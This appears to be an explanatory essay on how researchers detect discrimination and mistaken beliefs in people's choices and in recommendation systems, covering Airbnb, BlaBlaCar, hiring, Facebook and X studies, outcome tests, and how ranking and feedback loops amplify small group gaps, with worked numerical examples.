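Biechy and colleagues also studied confirmation bias, in which misperception depends on what the user already believes. The more confident Ben is in a driver, the more likely he is to count a bad ride as good. This can lead him to keep choosing a poor driver. In one simulation, 1,824 of 4,000 biased users were still stuck with their initial favourite after 1,000 rounds, although it succeeded only half the time and another option succeeded 80% of the time. It is not yet known whether choices alone can reveal this kind of bias.

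An observer can reveal a user's bias by changing the outcomes of their choices. In the simulated test, users began with an estimated success rate of 83% for one option and 33% and 38% for two others. The observer then made the first option fail every time. After 16 failures, an unbiased user's estimate for that option had dropped to 23%, so the user usually switched to another. A biased user who had counted every failure as a success now estimated the rate at 95% and kept choosing the same option.

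When the observer could force users to keep choosing the favourite, the two kinds of user reached 90% separation after 16 rounds (100% would mean that their behaviour never overlapped). When the observer could only spoil the outcomes of free choices, it took 27 rounds. Both figures are far below the 260 rounds that the theory guarantees to be enough. But the simulated bias was extreme, since users with this bias had a more than 99.9% chance of counting a failure as a success from the start. Some weaker biases did not produce 90% separation within 600 rounds.

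The same test cannot detect the fixed misperception in the first example, where v = 0. Ben, like Dev, counts every bad ride as bad, so forced failures affect their beliefs in the same way and the proof still holds. If v is above zero, Ben will count some forced failures as good, unlike Dev, so their choices can differ, but Biechy and colleagues do not calculate by how much. Forced successes, which they do not consider, should help when u is below 1. Ben would count 70% of them as good, while Dev would count all of them.

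None of this is ready to use on real people. On a dating app, the test that Biechy and colleagues propose would mean deliberately arranging bad dates. They write that 16 failures in a row would frustrate users and drive them away, and that researchers should never fabricate outcomes. They want tests to have users' consent, low stakes and evidence that users can check. They also warn against mistaking a correct belief for a bias, and point out that finding a bias does not correct it.

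### Changing only the name

Experimenters can rule out many circumstances as the cause of unequal choices by randomly assigning the name each chooser sees. Edelman, Luca and Svirsky (2017), in *Racial Discrimination in the Sharing Economy*, did this on Airbnb in July 2015. They created 20 guest accounts that had no photographs and differed only in name. Ten names were distinctively white and ten distinctively African American, and a quick survey confirmed that people read them that way. The researchers then sent one message to each of about 6,400 hosts in five American cities, choosing the account at random each time, to ask about a stay on a particular weekend.

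Hosts accepted about 50% of guests with white-sounding names and 42% of those with African American-sounding names. If each group sent half the messages, the margin of error on this 8-point gap is about 2.4 points. Because the researchers randomly assigned accounts to hosts, the gap cannot be explained by a ranking algorithm or by differences in past reviews, photographs or travel dates. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that the names may also have suggested a difference in social class.

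About a quarter of the properties whose hosts refused or did not answer were still listed as free just before the requested weekend. The researchers estimate that turning a guest away cost the median host $65 to $100 in expected income. Giving up that income fits Becker's account of people who pay to indulge a dislike, but a host who expected damage or trouble would also accept the loss.

Two further comparisons give some evidence about the cause. If hosts dislike contact with a group, the gap should be wider among those who share their home with guests. It was about the same for shared and whole properties, which is some evidence against pure dislike, though hosts may also dislike certain people using their home while they are away. The gap also disappeared among the 29% of hosts who had a recent review from an African American guest. Experience may have corrected these hosts' expectations,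 but hosts who had never discriminated were also more likely to have had such guests. The evidence that the gap differed between hosts with and without such a review was also weak (significant only at the 10% level).

Edelman and colleagues conclude that their experiment cannot rule out either taste or belief as the cause. All three hosts in the earlier example would have shown a gap in this experiment. A dating app could run a similar test by varying the name on otherwise identical profiles, but it would have the same limitation. Varying photographs is harder because two faces differ in more than ethnicity. Each group therefore needs many photographs that people find about equally attractive.

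### Adding reviews

If a gap comes from beliefs about a group, it should shrink as choosers learn more about each individual. In the example of the three hosts, the group expectation has a weight of 20% when a guest has one review and about 2.4% when the guest has ten equally informative reviews. With ten reviews, guests from group A need an average of 6.03. Both hosts with low expectations require 6.08 from group B, so their gap shrinks from 0.50 to 0.05. The host who dislikes group B still requires 6.44, a gap of 0.41.

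Bohren and colleagues prove that varying the number of such signals can reveal how much of a gap comes from preference. The extra information must be of the same kind, such as more reviews from past hosts. If a host sees a review and then a guest's job title, the host may trust job titles more for one group than the other, which makes the change in the gap hard to interpret.

Cui, Li and Zhang combined this idea with randomised names on Airbnb. Guests with African American-sounding names and no reviews were 19 percentage points less likely to be accepted than guests with white-sounding names. With a single positive review, the gap was too small to distinguish from zero. In *Fighting discrimination with reputation*, Lambin and Palikot (2026) cite that experiment and follow the effect of reviews over drivers' careers on BlaBlaCar, a French service where private drivers sell seats for long trips.

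Lambin and Palikot collected 557,031 BlaBlaCar listings between July 2017 and March 2019. They counted drivers as minority if their names or face-recognition software suggested Arab or African origin. Passengers saw each driver's name, photograph and past ratings before booking. After adjusting for price, distance, the value of the car and other differences, Lambin and Palikot found that the revenue gap between minority and other drivers narrowed as drivers gained experience. The site listed rides by departure time, so a ranking that learned from past choices could not have created the gap.

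| Driver's reviews | Minority drivers' revenue compared with similar drivers |
|---|---|
| 0–5 | −11.6% |
| 6–15 | −8.2% |
| More than 15 | −3.3% |

This pattern could arise without passengers learning anything if less successful minority drivers left the site early. Lambin and Palikot found that new minority drivers were no more likely to leave than others. They had a better test in a rail strike in spring 2018, which stopped trains for two days in every five. Drivers who happened to travel on those days sold about 50% more seats and so collected more reviews.

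After the strike, minority drivers with at most 15 reviews who had driven on a strike day earned €2.86 more per trip than similar minority drivers who had not. The gain for non-minority drivers with equally few reviews was €1.78. We would expect minority drivers to gain more if passengers had started with lower expectations of them. Their gain was 61% larger, but the difference was significant only at the 10% level. Experienced drivers in both groups had no measurable gain.

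### How wrong were the passengers?

Lambin and Palikot fitted a model of passengers' choices to separate mistaken expectations from accurate ones. They estimate that passengers expected a ride with a new minority driver to deserve 3.06 out of 5. After the ride, passengers gave those drivers 4.92 on average. Part of the difference arose because new drivers try especially hard to get good reviews. Taking into account this extra effort and minority drivers' long-run quality, they estimate that the correct expectation was 4.53, so passengers' expectations were about 1.5 points too low. In the long run, minority drivers' grades were only 0.108 points lower than other drivers' grades.

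The figure of 3.06 is less certain than it looks. The choice model puts passengers' reluctance to choose new minority drivers at 0.145 and the effect of one extra grade at 0.088. Dividing the first by the second gives a penalty of 1.65 grades, which the researchers subtract from the 4.71 that passengers expected of other new drivers to get 3.06. Their alternative estimates, 0.140 and 0.108, would give a penalty of 1.3 grades and an expectation of about 3.4. Passengers would still be far too pessimistic, but the size of their error depends on how much they care about ratings.

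In the model, a new minority driver can expect to earn €32.67 less profit over their time on the site than a new non-minority driver. If passengers had correct beliefs, the gap would shrink to €16.88. Lambin and Palikot attribute the remaining gap to accurate expectations, because a passenger who knew about the 0.108-grade difference would still slightly prefer new non-minority drivers.

The model cannot measure a dislike that stays constant as reviews accumulate, because it assumes that passengers treat minority and other drivers equally once they have 21 or more reviews. The 3.3% revenue gap among experienced drivers is consistent with a small dislike of this kind. The model also treats passengers' grades as a measure of true quality, but grades can be biased too. Lambin and Palikot cite a study in which replacing a five-star scale with a choice of two ratings eliminated a racial gap. If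 passengers grade minority drivers slightly more harshly, some of the "accurate" half is due to prejudice.

### Asking people what they expect

A more direct way to find mistaken beliefs is to ask choosers what they expect and compare their answers with the facts. Bohren and colleagues did this in an online hiring experiment. In the experiment, 589 people in the United States and India answered 50 mathematics questions. Then 577 others acted as employers and made wage offers after seeing profiles that listed nationality, sex, age and some trivial details, but no test scores.

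| | Americans compared with Indians |
|---|---|
| Wage offered, in cents | −2.14 |
| Correct answers | +0.65 |
| Correct answers that employers expected | −2.72 |

Employers offered Americans lower wages than the other group, although Americans scored slightly better. The employers had expected Americans to score much worse, and this mistaken belief was more than enough to explain the lower wages, which suggests that any dislike was slight and directed at the other group. An analyst who saw only the wages and scores would conclude that employers disliked Americans. The employers probably did not invent their beliefs to excuse their offers, because the half who had a large financial incentive to state their beliefs accurately gave almost the same answers as the rest.

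Some people believe bad things about a group because they dislike it, and they may go on believing them whatever the evidence. To test for this, the researchers told employers the true average scores and asked them to make ten more offers. The gap between offers to Indians and Americans fell by half, from 2.14 cents to 1.07. Employers who were only rationalising a dislike would have had little reason to change their offers.

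Such a test works best when the site has a clear fact to report. A rental site can tell hosts how many stays ended in a damage claim, but a dating site has no correct figure for how much Ben would enjoy a date with someone from group B.

### Comparing the results of accepted candidates

Becker also proposed a way to look for a double standard without asking anyone about their beliefs. If minority borrowers repay their loans more often than white borrowers, the bank may have lent only to exceptionally reliable minority applicants. This method, called an outcome test, compares success rates among the people accepted rather than acceptance rates.

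In *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016) show how the outcome test can mislead. Suppose white drivers have either a 1% or a 75% chance of carrying something illegal, Black drivers have either a 1% or a 50% chance, and police officers can tell which. The officers search everyone whose chance is at least 10%, so they find something in 75% of their searches of white drivers and 50% of their searches of Black drivers. They apply the same standard to both groups, but the test suggests that they search Black drivers on weaker suspicion. This happens because the test averages over everyone above the threshold, while a double standard affects only people close to it.

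To make this mistake less likely, Gaebler and Goel (2024) combine success rates with acceptance rates in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*. In their lending example, a bank lends to everyone with at least a 50% chance of repaying, and 71% of borrowers in one group repay, compared with 64% in the other. The first group also gets loans more often, which would be unexpected if the bank held it to a higher standard. Their test therefore finds discrimination only when a group has both a lower acceptance rate and a higher success rate.

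They prove that this conclusion is correct under a condition on how the groups differ. As one moves from candidates with a low chance of success to those with a high chance, one group's share of the candidates must either keep rising or keep falling. The condition held approximately in their data on loans, law school, bail and police searches. It can fail when it is easier to tell good candidates from bad ones in one group than in the other. Suppose hosts accept any guest with at least a 70% chance of a trouble-free stay:

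| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Guests' chances, half of the group each | 75% or 95% | 60% or 95% |
| Share accepted | 100% | 50% |
| Trouble-free stays among those accepted | 85% | 95% |

Group B has a lower acceptance rate and a higher success rate, even though the hosts apply the same standard to everyone. If the groups are the same size, group B makes up all of the guests with a 60% chance, none of those with a 75% chance and half of those with a 95% chance, so the condition fails. Simoiu and colleagues give an example in which two police forces have identical search and success rates but discriminate against opposite groups. They propose using differences between police departments to estimate the thresholds directly, but this requires assumptions about how suspicion varies among drivers.

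Even a sound outcome test would not identify the cause of a double standard. Of the three hosts described earlier, the one who dislikes group B and the one who underestimates it face guests of the same true quality and require the same reviews. They therefore accept the same guests, who behave equally well for both. Bohren and colleagues point out that an analyst who assumes beliefs are accurate will mistake the second of these hosts' underestimate for dislike.

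Outcome tests are particularly hard to use in dating. Lenders can check whether a borrower repaid, but a dating app has to choose what counts as success, such as a reply or a second date. Both also depend on the other person. If members of group B reply to Ben less often, his success rate with them will be lower whatever standard he used to choose whom to write to.

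## Comparing quick choices with what users say they want

Someone who gives each profile only a second or two may pass over people they would have liked after a closer look. If snap decisions are more prejudiced than considered ones, a system trained on snap decisions will learn a stronger prejudice than its users would accept on reflection. Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023) tested this idea in *Automating Automaticity*, using experiments with film recommendations and audits of Facebook. The National Bureau of Economic Research lists the paper as a January 2023 working paper and names no journal version. A 2025 trial registration with the same title covers online experiments, so the work may be continuing.

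Psychologists call a choice automatic when a person makes it with little attention or effort, and deliberate when they think it over. In an example from the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute, a person at a breakfast buffet automatically takes a doughnut but would choose a banana after some thought. Agan and colleagues call the considered choice the person's preference, though they accept that nobody can know for certain what anyone wants. The psychology behind their study has critics, and Astral Codex Ten's *Here's Why Automaticity Is Real Actually* answers an essay that rejects much of it.

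### A model of hurried choice

In the model, a post is worth u to a user, and g is 1 if its author belongs to another group and 0 otherwise. Bias discounts the value of other groups' posts by a fraction b, which is larger when the user is in a hurry. The chance of a click follows from the same logistic formula as the chance of a like, with a score of

s = u(1 − b × g).

A user has a 73% chance of clicking a post worth 1 if its author belongs to the user's own group. If the author belongs to another group, the chance falls to 69% for an unhurried user (b = 0.2) and 62% for a hurried one (b = 0.5). But an unbiased user who valued that post at 0.5 would also click 62% of the time. An auditor who has only hurried choices therefore cannot tell whether haste or preference lowered the click rate, and needs a second measurement, such as unhurried choices or users' own statements.

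When u is negative, the formula makes bias raise an out-group author's chance of a click. A post worth −2 has a 12% chance of a click, and halving its value to −1 raises the chance to 27%. This is common, because u is negative whenever the chance of a click is below 50%. In the film experiments people chose fewer than one in five of the films they saw, so the model, taken literally, predicts that haste would help the out-group. Subtracting a fixed penalty instead, s = u − b × g, fixes the problem, and the logistic model of likes does this with its "other group" coefficient. The experiments compare choices directly and do not depend on either formula.

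### Choosing films against the clock

Participants saw films three at a time, each with a genuine review and the name of a supposed recommender. They had to choose four of 42 films and received a link to watch one of them. The names suggested a race and a gender, and the researchers assigned them to films at random so that differences between the films could not create an own-group preference. About half the participants had five minutes, a warning that this was not much time, and a clock that counted milliseconds. The others had 15 minutes, were told that this was plenty, and saw a slower clock.

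Agan and colleagues report that the 981 people in their first experiment were 1.4 percentage points more likely to choose a film recommended by someone from their own group when unhurried, and 3.1 points more likely when hurried. The table below uses the slightly different figures from their regression table. Its last two columns show how many places higher an algorithm ranked own-group recommendations after training on each set of choices.

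| | Choices, unhurried | Choices, hurried | Ranking, unhurried | Ranking, hurried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 0.9 points | 3.0 points | 1.0 places | 2.7 places |
| Experiment 2 | 0.8 points | 0.5 points | 1.9 places | 3.3 places |

In the first experiment, time pressure mainly reduced how often participants chose out-group recommendations. Hurried participants chose 16.4% of the out-group recommendations they saw, while unhurried participants chose 18.2%. Both groups chose about 19% of own-group recommendations. Time pressure widened the gap between own-group and out-group rates by 2.1 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 2 points.

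The second experiment, with 753 white men, did not repeat this result. The own-group advantage in choices was not statistically significant with or without haste, and haste reduced it by 0.3 points, give or take 2.4. Agan and colleagues write that 0.5 points is 12% of the out-group's rate, but that rate was 12.7%, so the correct figure is about 4%. If we average the two experiments, giving more weight to the more precise one, haste adds about 1.1 points, give or take 1.5, so the central claim about choices remains unproven.

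Two features of the design may have weakened the effect. In the first experiment, the unhurried participants used only 5.7 of their 15 minutes, while the hurried ones used 3.8, so the contrast was mild. The researchers also counted a recommender as own-group if the recommender shared the participant's race or gender. For a white man, the out-group was therefore only women who were not white, and his choices cannot show whether he was responding to race or gender.

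Agan and colleagues think that the names influenced hurried people without their noticing. They argue that if people had used names as a clue to whether they would like a film, names should have mattered in both conditions. That does not quite follow. A host gives more weight to a guest's group when the guest has one review than when the guest has ten, and a participant with no time to read the reviews is in a similar position. A belief such as "people like me recommend films I like" would therefore have more influence in the hurried condition, even if the participant applied it consciously.

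### Can an algorithm reveal bias that its training data hide?

For each condition, Agan and colleagues trained a random forest, an algorithm that averages the predictions of many decision trees, on the choices of 70% of the users. The ten inputs included the race and gender of both the user and the recommender. Both algorithms then ranked films for the same set of remaining users. In the second experiment, the rankings significantly favoured own-group recommenders, although the choices had shown no significant preference. The researchers conclude that a bias can be detectable in an algorithm even when it is not detectable in the choices used to train it.

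They attribute this to the large amount of noise in each choice, which a prediction averages away. They illustrate the effect with simulated posts whose click rates depend on the author's group (a difference of 0.01), visible features (standard deviation 0.01) and noise (standard deviation 0.05). With 1,000 posts, the average p-value was 0.030 for the clicks and 0.002 for the predictions. The p-value is the chance of seeing a gap at least as large as the one observed if the groups were equal.

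The extra precision is not real. The predictions in the simulation come from a linear regression on group and visible features, fitted by minimising the sum of squared errors, Σ(c − ĉ)², where c is the actual click rate and ĉ the predicted one. At the minimum, the errors within each group add up to zero, so each group's average prediction equals its average click rate, and the gap between the groups is the same in the predictions as in the clicks. If chance enlarged the gap in the clicks, it enlarged the gap in the predictions by the same amount. The predictions only vary less around each group's average, which makes the test overstate how precisely the averages are known.

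The size of the mistake is easy to work out. With 500 posts in each group, the standard error of the gap is

√(0.01² + 0.05²) × √(1/500 + 1/500) = 0.0032.

A test on the predictions leaves out the noise, so its standard error is 0.01 × √(1/500 + 1/500) = 0.0006. If the groups were equal, the test would find a significant difference about 70% of the time, instead of the intended 5%.

The researchers used random forests, not linear regressions, and tested them on users whose choices were not in the training data. Testing on new users guards against some errors, but an algorithm that has learned a chance pattern from its training data will apply it to new users too. A sound test would draw new samples of training users, retrain the algorithm on each, and measure how much the own-group advantage varies. The published standard errors appear to treat each trained algorithm as fixed.

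An auditor who wants to know whether a ranking puts one group lower can evaluate the algorithm as it is, since people lose the same exposure whether the algorithm learned prejudice or noise. But the ranking can't provide extra evidence about users' preferences, because everything in it about those preferences came from their choices.

Ranking does turn small differences into large ones, and a third experiment measured the consequences. Agan and colleagues asked 757 white men to choose films in a hurry, from a list either in random order or in the order given by the hurried algorithm from the second experiment. The algorithm put own-group recommenders 8.3 places higher, about as large an effect as a film belonging to the participant's favourite genre. In the random order, the own-group advantage in choices was 0.8 points and not significant. The algorithm's order increased it by 3.5 points,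 with a margin of about 2.4. (The appendix gives the resulting advantage as 3.6 points, but the regression table implies 4.3.)

The researchers call this a "double penalty" because people from other groups appear lower in the list and users then choose them less often. Participants with the algorithm's list also read that it showed what the researchers thought they would like most. This may have made them trust the top of the list, which could explain part of the increase.

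### Two rankings on Facebook

Facebook's News Feed ranks posts, many of them from a user's friends, and its People You May Know feature suggests new friends. Agan and colleagues expected users to react to posts more automatically than they send friend requests. The 300 people surveyed described their friend requests as more deliberate on all nine measures. The gaps ranged from 0.05 to 0.53 standard deviations, and the gap on a simple average of the measures was 0.22.

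For the American audit, 662 Facebook users shared their screens with an interviewer on Zoom between March and October 2020. They went through the first 60 posts in their feed and rated those written by people from 1 ("can skip") to 7 ("definitely want to see"). The interviewer recorded each author's apparent race, and mistakes in these labels would usually make a gap between groups look smaller. About 440 participants also went through 60 friend suggestions. The researchers repeated the audit with just under 200 people in India, comparing Hindus and Muslims. The table shows how many places higher members of a participant's own group appeared after adjusting for participants' ratings, with 95% confidence intervals.

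| | United States (race) | India (religion) |
|---|---|---|
| News Feed posts | 1.19 (0.78 to 1.60) | 1.11 (0.33 to 1.89) |
| Friend suggestions | −0.24 (−0.66 to 0.19) | 0.15 (−0.53 to 0.83) |

In the American feed, a post with an own-group author appeared about one place higher out of sixty. A post that a user rated one standard deviation higher appeared only 1.69 places higher, so having an own-group author was worth about 0.7 of a standard deviation in how much the user wanted to see the post. An own-group author also raised a post's chance of being among the first ten by 2.2 percentage points, from about 17%. In India, the corresponding increase was 0.7 points and not significant.

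A gap in one system and no detectable gap in the other do not by themselves show that the systems differ. In the United States, the difference between the two gaps was 1.43 places, well above its margin of about 0.6 if the two estimates are independent. But the American sample was young, about two-thirds female and around 40% Asian. When the researchers reweighted it to resemble the national population, the friend-suggestion estimate rose to 0.35 and became much less certain, and the difference shrank to 0.84 places, with a margin of 1.2. In India the difference was 0.96, with a margin of about 1.0. The evidence that News Feed favours users' own group is therefore a good deal stronger than the evidence that it does so more than People You May Know.

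### Were the ratings honest, and were the systems comparable?

American participants rated own-group and out-group posts almost equally, so the News Feed gap does not match what they said they wanted. They may have been hiding a preference, since they gave their ratings aloud to a stranger who could see the posts. Some may have been a little kinder to posts by people of another race.

Agan and colleagues reply that participants did not know the study concerned race. When 50 participants were asked to guess its purpose, none mentioned race. Agan and colleagues also argue that hiding a preference would require a running tally of ratings for each group, but a participant could just add a little to every out-group rating. The size of the gap is a better defence, because participants would have had to overrate out-group posts by about 0.7 of a standard deviation, more than one point on the seven-point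 scale, to explain all 1.19 places. If the ratings were noisy, a smaller exaggeration would be enough, because true preference would then affect the ranking by more than the estimated 1.69 places. Even so, politeness seems unlikely to explain the whole gap.

The researchers' other, weaker defence is that the same politeness should have distorted the ratings of friend suggestions, where they found no bias. But they asked participants how familiar each suggested person was, not whether they wanted to see or add that person, and few people would feel embarrassed about not recognising someone. The different question also means that the two audits hold different things constant, stated preference in the audit of posts and familiarity in the audit of friend suggestions.

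The two systems differ in many ways besides how hastily people use them. News Feed can use years of reactions to a friend's posts, while friend suggestions involve people the user may have had no contact with and may depend heavily on mutual friends. If users are closer to friends of their own race, a feed that favours close friends will favour own-group posts, even if users consider every reaction carefully. The researchers checked part of this by asking 120 participants which posts were by relatives. Among posts by non-relatives, own-group posts still appeared 1.16 places higher, but that comparison did not adjust for how close the friendships were. Both audits examined only the order of the first 60 items, so they could not detect bias in which posts or people Facebook selected for those places.

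Only the film experiments varied haste and nothing else, and their results on what people chose conflict. The Facebook audits show that a ranking can depart from what users say they want along racial and religious lines, but they do not establish that automatic behaviour is the reason.

Agan and colleagues also report that, for American participants, own-group authors wrote 44.7% of the posts they most wanted to see, 50.5% of the first ten that Facebook showed them, and 59.9% of the last ten they had liked, reacted to or commented on. The researchers interpret this as another double penalty, because the feed favours the own group more than users want and users' reactions favour it even more.

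These percentages are hard to trust. The first two come from 654 people and the third from only 102 of them. They also conflict with the study's summary statistics, in which own-group authors wrote about 60% of the posts in the most-wanted quarter and 63% of those in the first ten places. This is probably because the summary statistics cover only posts by people, while the lower percentages also count posts by companies in the total. Dividing the number of own-group posts in the first ten places by ten does give about 50%. If the 59.9% excludes companies, it is no higher than the own group's 60% share of all posts by people, and the apparent rise disappears.

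### Correcting a ranking with a small survey

Since a platform records far more clicks than survey answers, Agan and colleagues propose using the answers only to estimate how clicks go wrong. The platform asks some users how much they want to see certain posts, puts the answers on the same scale as clicks, and trains a model to predict the difference, u − c, from a post's and user's features, x. It then adds the predicted difference to its usual score:

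corrected score = predicted click rate + predicted (u − c).

Suppose users click on 12% of posts from group A and 8% from group B, but their survey answers imply that they would choose 11% of each on reflection. The correction subtracts 1 percentage point from the predicted click rate of posts from group A and adds 3 points for group B. A new post from group B with a predicted click rate of 9% then scores 12%, and ranks above a post from group A whose score falls from 12.5% to 11.5%.

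If the click estimate and the correction used the same features and unlimited data, their sum would equal the predicted survey answer. Separating them helps because the platform can estimate clicks in fine detail from billions of records and needs the survey only for broad patterns in the error. The platform also does not need group labels, because a ranking can disadvantage a group only if its inputs partly reveal who belongs to it, and the correction can use the same inputs.

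The survey may still need thousands of answers. If haste lowers the click rate on a group's posts from 20% to 18%, the survey needs about 3,100 yes-or-no answers about those posts to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, even when the click rate is known exactly. The people who answer must also resemble those who do not.

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, cite a workshop where 18 experts from seven large platforms agreed that many platforms already predict users' survey answers and use these predictions in their rankings, and that this can help to keep users. Engagement still dominates the rankings, partly because survey answers are scarce. Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithms as A Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium*, suggest using AI more ambitiously, as a thought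 partner that helps people work out their considered preferences.

Agan and colleagues also propose a correction that needs no survey, for platforms that record several kinds of behaviour. If pausing over a post is more automatic than sharing it, the difference between the two should show which posts gain an advantage when users act quickly. But this requires an assumption about how much automatic bias remains in the slower behaviour. Suppose the own-group advantage is 4 points in pauses and 2 points in shares. If sharing is free of automatic bias, users have a considered preference of 2 points for their own group. If sharing has half the automatic bias of pausing, they have no considered preference at all. The behaviour is consistent with both assumptions, so it can't identify the considered preference on its own.

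It is not even clear that slower behaviour is closer to what people want. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, studied 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter), comparing the values they said they held, such as tradition or concern for others, with the values expressed in posts. The accounts they followed broadly matched their values, with an average correlation of 0.30. For the posts that the algorithm promoted, the correlation was −0.15. For engagement, the figures were:

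| | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Reposts | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Likes | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Replies | −0.07 | 0.06 |

Writing a reply takes more effort than pressing "like", but people often reply to posts that annoy them. A platform that treated replies as the more deliberate signal would therefore adjust its ranking in the wrong direction. The result for replies is based on little data, since only about 7% of the 961 recorded engagements were replies. Also, people do not necessarily want to see posts that express the values they hold.

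### When people deliberately prefer their own side

Correcting a recommendation system towards users' stated preferences reduces own-group bias only if those preferences are less biased than the users' clicks. Milli and colleagues found a case where the stated preferences were probably no less biased. For each of 806 American Twitter users in February 2023, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. They then asked the user about each tweet, including whether the user wanted to see tweets like it.

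The algorithm selected tweets that were angrier, more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents than the most recent tweets were. Users said they wanted the algorithm's tweets slightly more overall (by 0.06 standard deviations), but wanted its political tweets less (by 0.18). So far this agrees with Agan and colleagues, since what people engaged with differed from what they said they wanted.

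Milli and colleagues then built a third list for each user from the ten tweets they most wanted to see. It was less partisan and less hostile than the algorithm's list, almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the user's political opponents. It had fewer attacks on the user's own side but about as many on the other side. Ranking by stated preference would therefore have shown people more of their own political group, the opposite of what Agan and colleagues would expect for race and religion.

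Milli and colleagues suggest that political loyalty is partly a deliberate preference, which people will state openly. They also warn that each list drew on only about 20 tweets, half of them selected for engagement, so there may have been few civil tweets from opponents to choose. When they broke ties between equally wanted tweets in favour of the less hostile ones, the list contained less hostility to the other side without increasing exposure to the user's own side. People presumably find it much easier to say that they would rather not read their political opponents than to say the same of another race, so the contrast between the two studies may partly reflect what people are willing to admit.

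Ethnic preference in dating could resemble either case. Some users set ethnic filters, which is a very deliberate choice. Others, like the Coffee Meets Bagel users who selected "no preference", may choose differently from what they say. An app could test whether haste contributes by making randomly selected users wait a few seconds before they can like or pass. If the choice gap narrowed among users who had said they had no preference, haste would account for part of it, and the company would have a reason to give their answer more weight than their quickest likes. The app should show no new profile information during the wait, because that could also narrow the gap.

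## Measuring what the system adds to users' preferences

Even with exact data on how much its users like each candidate, an app could show one group far less than those preferences suggest. A list has few places, and sorting gives them to the best-liked candidates, among whom a small difference between two groups' averages has the largest effect. *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings* (2018) gives an example in which slight differences in job seekers' relevance lead to large differences in their exposure. In one of the paper's experiments, the ranking most useful to searchers gave one group 1.75 times as much exposure as the other, relative to each group's relevance.

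### How sorting enlarges a small gap

Suppose 100 people could appear on Ben's list, 80 from the majority and 20 from a minority. The system predicts that he would like 20% of the majority candidates and 18% of the minority ones. Within each group, the predictions for individual candidates follow a normal distribution, and the ten candidates with the highest predictions fill the list's ten places. The makeup of the list depends heavily on how widely the predictions vary.

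| | Standard deviation of 2 points | Standard deviation of 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction needed for the top ten | 22.3% | 26.1% |
| Majority candidates who reach it | 12.1% | 11.2% |
| Minority candidates who reach it | 1.5% | 5.3% |
| Minority's share of the ten places | 3.0% | 10.6% |

The minority makes up 20% of the candidates in both columns. With the narrow spread, a majority candidate needs a prediction 2.3 points (1.2 standard deviations) above the majority's average, and about one in eight has one. A minority candidate needs a prediction 4.3 points (2.2 standard deviations) above the minority's average, and only one in 67 has one. With the wide spread, the same 2-point gap between the groups is only 0.4 of a standard deviation, so individual differences matter more. The minority does worse on shorter lists, and its chance of getting first place is about 1% with the narrow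 spread and 7 or 8% with the wide one.

The minority's share of places depends on the spread of the model's predictions, which can be much smaller than the spread of candidates' real appeal. Suppose real like rates have a standard deviation of 5 points within each group, but the model can explain only 16% of that variance. Its predictions will then have a standard deviation of √0.16 × 5 = 2 points. If the model has also learned the groups' averages from patterns in the likes, it will give the minority 3% of the places, while a perfect model would give it 10.6%. A model's ranking depends more on group averages when it can predict less about individuals.

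Exposure also depends on an item's position in the list. *Fairness in Rankings and Recommendations* (2021) gives an example in which one group's items get 25% less exposure when each position is weighted by a standard estimate of the attention it attracts.

In matchmaking, the system multiplies the predicted chance that Ben likes a candidate by the predicted chance that the candidate likes him. Suppose minority candidates would like Ben 18% of the time and majority candidates 20%, and that the two sides' likes vary independently. The average chance of a match is then 3.24% with a minority candidate and 4.00% with a majority one. The relative gap between the groups nearly doubles, from 10% to 19%, but the relative spread within each group grows only about 1.4 times, so the groups overlap less. The minority's share of the top ten drops from 3% to about 1% with the narrow spread, and from 10.6%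 to about 8% with the wide one. If both groups prefer their own members, multiplying helps minority candidates on minority viewers' lists, but there are fewer of those lists.

### When the model knows less about one group

A gap between groups can appear even if viewers like both equally. Suppose both groups average 20% and their members' real appeal varies by 5 points, but the model has so few records of minority candidates that its predictions for them vary by only 2 points. Almost all of them fall between 16% and 24%, while a place in the top ten requires nearly 26%, so the minority gets about 0.4% of the places. *Fairness in Ranking under Disparate Uncertainty* (2023) gives a smaller example. Two groups have the same number of relevant candidates on average, but the highest prediction is 0.7 in one group and 0.5 in the other, so when candidates are sorted by prediction, those from the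 first group take the first four places.

This happens because a cautious model predicts close to the average when it has little evidence. A system that ranks by raw like rates makes the opposite error. *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance* (2020) shows that selecting only a few people favours the group with noisier estimates, because more of its members look exceptional by luck. If the app had shown each minority candidate only 20 times and the others very often, a minority candidate with eight likes would have a like rate of 40%, and the minority would get about 46% of the top ten. That advantage would fade as the lucky candidates were shown more often.

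### The loop over several rounds

Each retraining can repeat the previous ranking's skew, because when the system shows a group less often, it collects less evidence that any of the group's members are exceptionally appealing.

Viewers again like 20% of the majority and 18% of the minority, and individual appeal varies by 5 points. The model knows both averages. For each candidate, it combines the group's average with the candidate's own record, giving the record a weight of n / (n + 64) after n displays. The 64 is the variance of a single yes-or-no answer (0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16) divided by the variance of candidates' appeal (0.05² = 0.0025). The predictions then have a standard deviation of

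5 × √(n / (n + 64)) points.

In the first round, the app shows each person 64 times, to viewers chosen at random. Each later round has the same total number of displays, but the app shows viewers only the people in their top ten. These lists differ enough between viewers that each group's displays are spread evenly among its members.

| Ranking | Minority's share if the model trains only on the latest round | Minority's share if it trains on all records |
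|---|---|---|
| 1st | 7.8% | 7.8% |
| 2nd | 1.8% | 6.9% |
| 3rd | below 0.1% | 6.9% |
| 10th | below 0.1% | 8.5% |

The first ranking shows each minority member about 25 times and each majority member about 74 times. If the app discards older records, its predictions for minority members bunch closer together, and almost none of those members reach the top ten. Two rounds later the group has practically disappeared, although no viewer's preferences have changed. If the app keeps every record, the minority's share dips and then recovers, because the app eventually has enough records to identify appealing members, even when records accumulate slowly. The share climbs towards 10.6%, which is what sorting by perfect predictions would produce.

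Whether a loop grows or settles depends on how strongly one round affects the next. Suppose a minority member would get 0.9 times the exposure of a majority member without any loop, and that each round's ratio is

0.9 × (previous ratio)^k.

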